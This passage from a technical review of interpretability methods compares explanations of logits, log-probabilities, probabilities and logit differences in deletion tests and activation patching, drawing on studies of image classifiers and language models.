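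On this reading, a deletion score correctly measures how the network responds to the altered images, even when those images are unfamiliar to it. The ResNet-50 that classifies a partly blacked-out flatworm as a crossword puzzle really does respond to black squares that way, which is useful to know if black squares are expected in use. But the score doesn't show that the network relied on the deleted patches in the intact photograph. Researchers who use a deletion area to call one map more faithful than another usually want to draw that wider conclusion.

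The defence applies to all the outputs, but the wider conclusion needs different support for each. When the predicted class's logit falls, the other logits may have fallen with it, so the evaluator has to check whether the differences between logits also changed. A sampled class's probability may rise because its rivals lost evidence or because the replacement resembles the sampled class. Recording every logit and repeating the test with a different replacement would both help to separate these explanations.

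Planted triggers allow a cleaner test because the evaluator can replace the trigger with the pixels from the same location in the clean image. The result is an ordinary photograph, so a change in the output is much harder to attribute to the replacement itself.

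## Evidence from language models, where each possible next token is a class

Most of the classifiers discussed so far sort images into between two and 1,000 classes. A language model is also a classifier. It writes text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Each possible next token is a class, so there are usually tens of thousands of classes, and the tokens already in the text are the features. The formulas for softmax, gradients, shared shifts and logit differences are the same.

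### Choosing a rival token

The choice of a second class matters more in language models because the vocabulary is so large. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 completes with "barking". An ordinary map of "barking" usually gives the highest score to "from". This is reasonable because "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing", which rules out most of the vocabulary, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than another verb. Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the output for a chosen alternative, which they call a foil, from the output for the predicted token. The resulting map highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

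A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would be a weak rival. Most tokens are the wrong part of speech, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, so grammar alone separates them from "barking". Subtracting the logit of such a token should leave most of the evidence from the input word "from", and the map would look much like the ordinary one. The drawn token's probability is also tiny, as it usually is for a sampled class in an image network.

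Yin and Neubig tested chosen foils on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A rule identified the word that determines which sentence is correct, here "teenagers". Contrastive maps generally ranked that word higher than ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. But the test favors contrastive maps because the foil differs from the correct word only in the feature being tested. An ordinary map of "themselves" should also highlight "helping", which calls for an object, but the scoring doesn't count that as correct.

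They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with input times gradient and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The contrastive version's advantage was statistically significant but small. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the students' accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, whichever explanation they saw.

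Finding a good foil takes work outside such prepared pairs. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied mistakes that small language models made on standard benchmarks. They explained the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative, which they chose as follows:

1. Find the first token at which the answer goes wrong. Four language models proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed.
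2. Try the most probable alternatives at that position, and keep the highest-ranked one that leads to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong token.
3. Discard the case unless the wrong token's logit is more than 1 higher, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. Reduced numerical precision alone can change logits by about 0.5.

About one in five failures across the four benchmarks passed all the steps: 17% for long agent tasks, about 20% for coding and for following instructions, and 41% for mathematics. Tan and colleagues found the resulting maps informative for some failures but not all. Choosing a rival token therefore makes the question clearer, but many real mistakes have no single rival token that would have corrected them.

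### Three scores for the same token

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, directly compared maps of the logit, log-probability and probability. The "contract" is a list of five things to state with any attribution map of a language model: the score it explains, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which features can receive attribution. Nguyen varied some of these one at a time to see how much the maps changed.

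The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer. It generated answers of up to 16 tokens to 120 factual questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open. For each score, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline to the same answer tokens, then compared how the maps ranked the prompt's tokens using Spearman rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

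| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

Nguyen also tested holding the model's earlier answer tokens fixed so that only the prompt could receive attribution. This altered the ranking about as much as changing the score did. The rankings with and without the tokens held fixed had a correlation of 0.63.

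Log-probability and probability agree least, although their gradients at any single input rank the features identically. Their Integrated Gradients rankings differ because the token's probability varies along the path that the method follows.

Suppose the token's probability rises from 0.00001 at the baseline to 0.9 at the real prompt. The rise from 0.00001 to 0.1 accounts for 81% of the total change in log-probability but only 11% of the change in probability. The log-probability map therefore mostly shows how the token became a plausible candidate, while the probability map mostly shows how it overtook the other candidates.

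Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. The choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly along the path, and gradients do not capture these jumps, so the scores do not sum to the change in the output as they should. With 200 steps, the median discrepancy was 47% of that change, and holding the choice of sub-networks constant reduced it to 17%. Computing the same score twice with different numbers of steps would show how much this error lowers the correlations. Without that check, Nguyen's figures are good evidence that the score matters in this model, but they do not reliably indicate how much it matters in other models.

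The correlations also don't show which score to explain. Nguyen recommends that a deletion test measure the same score that the map explains. This is sensible for comparing maps of one score, but it means each of the three scores has a different test, so the results can't be used to choose between the scores.

### Word deletions scored by probability and log-odds

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured the effects of the same word deletions in both probability and log-odds. The study covers language models adapted to choose from a list of options and return a probability for each, instead of writing text. The main comparison used Tev1-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, on 100 texts. Some were pairs of sentences, and the model judged whether one followed from the other. The rest were invented notes about emergency patients, which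 the model sorted by urgency. It answered both a three-way and a yes-or-no question about each text.

LIME and KernelSHAP explained the probability of the predicted option. S1-SHAP is KernelSHAP applied to the log-odds, so it differs from KernelSHAP only in the output it explains. Delaunay deleted the highest-scored 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the resulting drops in the scored output, where a larger drop is better.

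| Task | Scored output | LIME | KernelSHAP | S1-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three-way | Probability | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| | Log-odds | 4.803 | 4.709 | 4.927 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | Probability | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.497 |
| | Log-odds | 5.139 | 4.992 | 4.806 |
| Patient notes, three-way | Probability | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| | Log-odds | 2.811 | 2.868 | 2.811 |
| Patient notes, yes or no | Probability | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.445 |
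| | Log-odds | 2.772 | 2.462 | 2.681 |

The best-scoring method depended on the scored output in one of the four tasks, the three-way question about patient notes. LIME scored best by probability and KernelSHAP scored best by log-odds. The margins were small, and both methods explain the probability, so the change cannot be due to methods scoring better on the output they explain.

The comparison between KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP is more informative. Each did better on two tasks, and in every task the method that did better by probability also did better by log-odds. The BackX benchmark gave a similar result for logits and probabilities. When Delaunay combined results from four models, S1-SHAP did significantly better than KernelSHAP by log-odds, but there was no detectable difference by probability. Explaining the scored output therefore seems to help slightly on average, but not reliably enough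 to predict which method will do better on a particular task.

Log-odds have a clearer advantage when any one of several words is enough to produce the answer. In Delaunay's illustration, a patient note contains two signs of an emergency. Deleting one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the deleted sign looks unimportant when measured by probability.

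Delaunay tested this with planted rules, such as an instruction to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contains either of two code words. Both KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP ranked the code words first in every case where any one of them was enough to trigger the rule. The methods differed when Delaunay used Shapley values for pairs of words to measure how much each word's effect depended on the presence of another.

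| Planted rule | Rule recovered from probabilities | Rule recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 92% |

When any one of three words is sufficient, the probability often stays near 1 whether or not a particular pair is present, so there is little change to measure. When the rule requires both words, most altered texts have probabilities near zero. Log-odds then magnify small, irrelevant changes, and the probability works better. The best output to explain can therefore depend on how the evidence combines, even for a single model's predicted class.

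### Components that suppress other answers

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution method that scores both input tokens and internal components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its final internal state by a vector for that token. The method sends this vector backwards through a linear approximation of the network, and it estimates every component's contribution to the logit with one forward and one backward pass.

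Jantsch and colleagues explain the logit rather than the probability because the softmax gradient vanishes when the model is confident, and because any error introduced at the softmax would spread through the whole network. They acknowledge that their method therefore misses components that help an answer by suppressing the alternatives.

Suppose we add a feature to the worked classifier that lowers the dog logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.876 to 0.976, but the feature scores zero in the cat logit map. It scores 2 in a map of the cat logit minus the dog logit.

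Researchers often study suppression in language models with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". Jantsch and colleagues disabled the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then restored them in order of score, highest first. The probability of the correct name rose above 140% of its original value, then dipped as they restored components with opposing effects. They attribute the dip partly to explaining logits, which misses gains in probability from suppressing other names, and partly to errors in their approximation. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

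Their example of a missed component is negative name mover heads, which make the correct name, "Mary", less likely. If such a head lowers the logit for "Mary", a map of that logit can give it a negative score, so the map does not miss it. A better example is a head that lowers only the logit for "John", which that map would miss but a map of the difference between the two names' logits would detect. Neither map would detect a head that lowers only a third name's logit.

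Jantsch and colleagues' method explains the logit, but it also did well on a test that used probability. When they scored input tokens instead of components and measured the probability of the correct token, their method had the best combined result on all three datasets.

### How logit differences became the usual choice

Much of the preference for logit differences comes from activation patching, an experiment that swaps internal values between two runs of a model. It works as follows:

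1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the value of one component with the saved value from the first run.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The last step needs a scored output. It could be the probability of "Paris", or the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

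Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice between probability and logit difference can change where a model appears to process a fact. They patched the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL at each token of the prompt, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the second prompt in each pair with random noise instead of a different subject, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the effect measured by logit difference was larger at the middle tokens than at the last one.

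Probability can exaggerate such peaks because the effect of a given logit change on it depends on the starting point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The paper considers logit differences more natural for these models because components add their outputs together, and each addition changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount.

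A probability can't fall below zero, which causes trouble here as it does in deletion tests of unlikely classes. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments with names, the altered prompt left the correct name with an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that average by at most 0.03, and the probability score missed one of the two negative name mover heads. The logit difference detected both. It also cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which is useful for explaining why the model chose "Mary" over "John".

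Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the correct answer's logit did not rise. This is likely when a patch damages the model generally, since the altered prompt usually makes the wrong answer very probable and the damage lowers its logit. They recommend checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately and comparing several metrics, although they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

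They endorse single logits more cautiously. A single logit has an arbitrary zero point, but in their experience it tends to work. One reason may be that TransformerLens, a popular library for this research, makes the average logit zero by default, which removes any shift shared by all the logits.

The two tokens also have to represent the behaviour under study. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured sentiment in GPT-2 Small by the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". This difference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time when they deleted a sentiment word from a sentence, and 70% of the time when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence.

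Their attribution maps explained a different output, the log-odds from a small classifier trained on the model's internal features. For one version of that classifier, the rankings from three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but across all 116 features tested, no ranking correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects on the language model. The maps may have been inaccurate, and the small classifier may also have used the features differently from the language model, but comparing the methods with one another could not reveal either problem.

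### Which lessons apply to image classifiers

The advice about rivals carries over well to image classifiers, where a similar breed of dog can serve as the rival, as "crying" did for the language model. When an image classifier makes a mistake, the correct label is an obvious rival, so there is no need to search for the first wrong token or test replacements as Tan and colleagues did. The warning about suppression also applies, because a patch of fur that counts only against a similar breed is absent from the predicted breed's logit map but can appear in a map of the difference between the two breeds' logits.

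S1-SHAP's use of log-odds is also easy to apply to other classifiers, because it needs only probabilities. Someone using an image classifier through an online service that doesn't return logits can still calculate log-odds, provided the service doesn't round small probabilities to zero.

We should not expect Nguyen's correlations to hold for photographs, because they come from one method, one unusual network design and a baseline of all-zero token vectors that corresponds to no real text. But the reason log-probability and probability disagree does carry over, because it applies to any method that adds up gradients along a path.

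The argument for logit differences from activation patching applies only partly to image classifiers. It relies on components whose outputs add up. Vision transformers have such components, but pixels rarely contribute to a logit independently of one another. Shifts shared by all logits may also be a smaller problem in image classifiers trained with SGD than in language models trained with Adam, so a single logit may be safer to explain in those classifiers.

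Patching is more practical for text than for images because swapping "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum" leaves a normal sentence, whereas swapping regions between two photographs usually leaves visible seams and mismatched objects. The closest image equivalent is to replace a planted trigger with the pixels from the clean version of the same photograph. An experimenter could score that swap by the difference between the target class's logit and the true class's logit.
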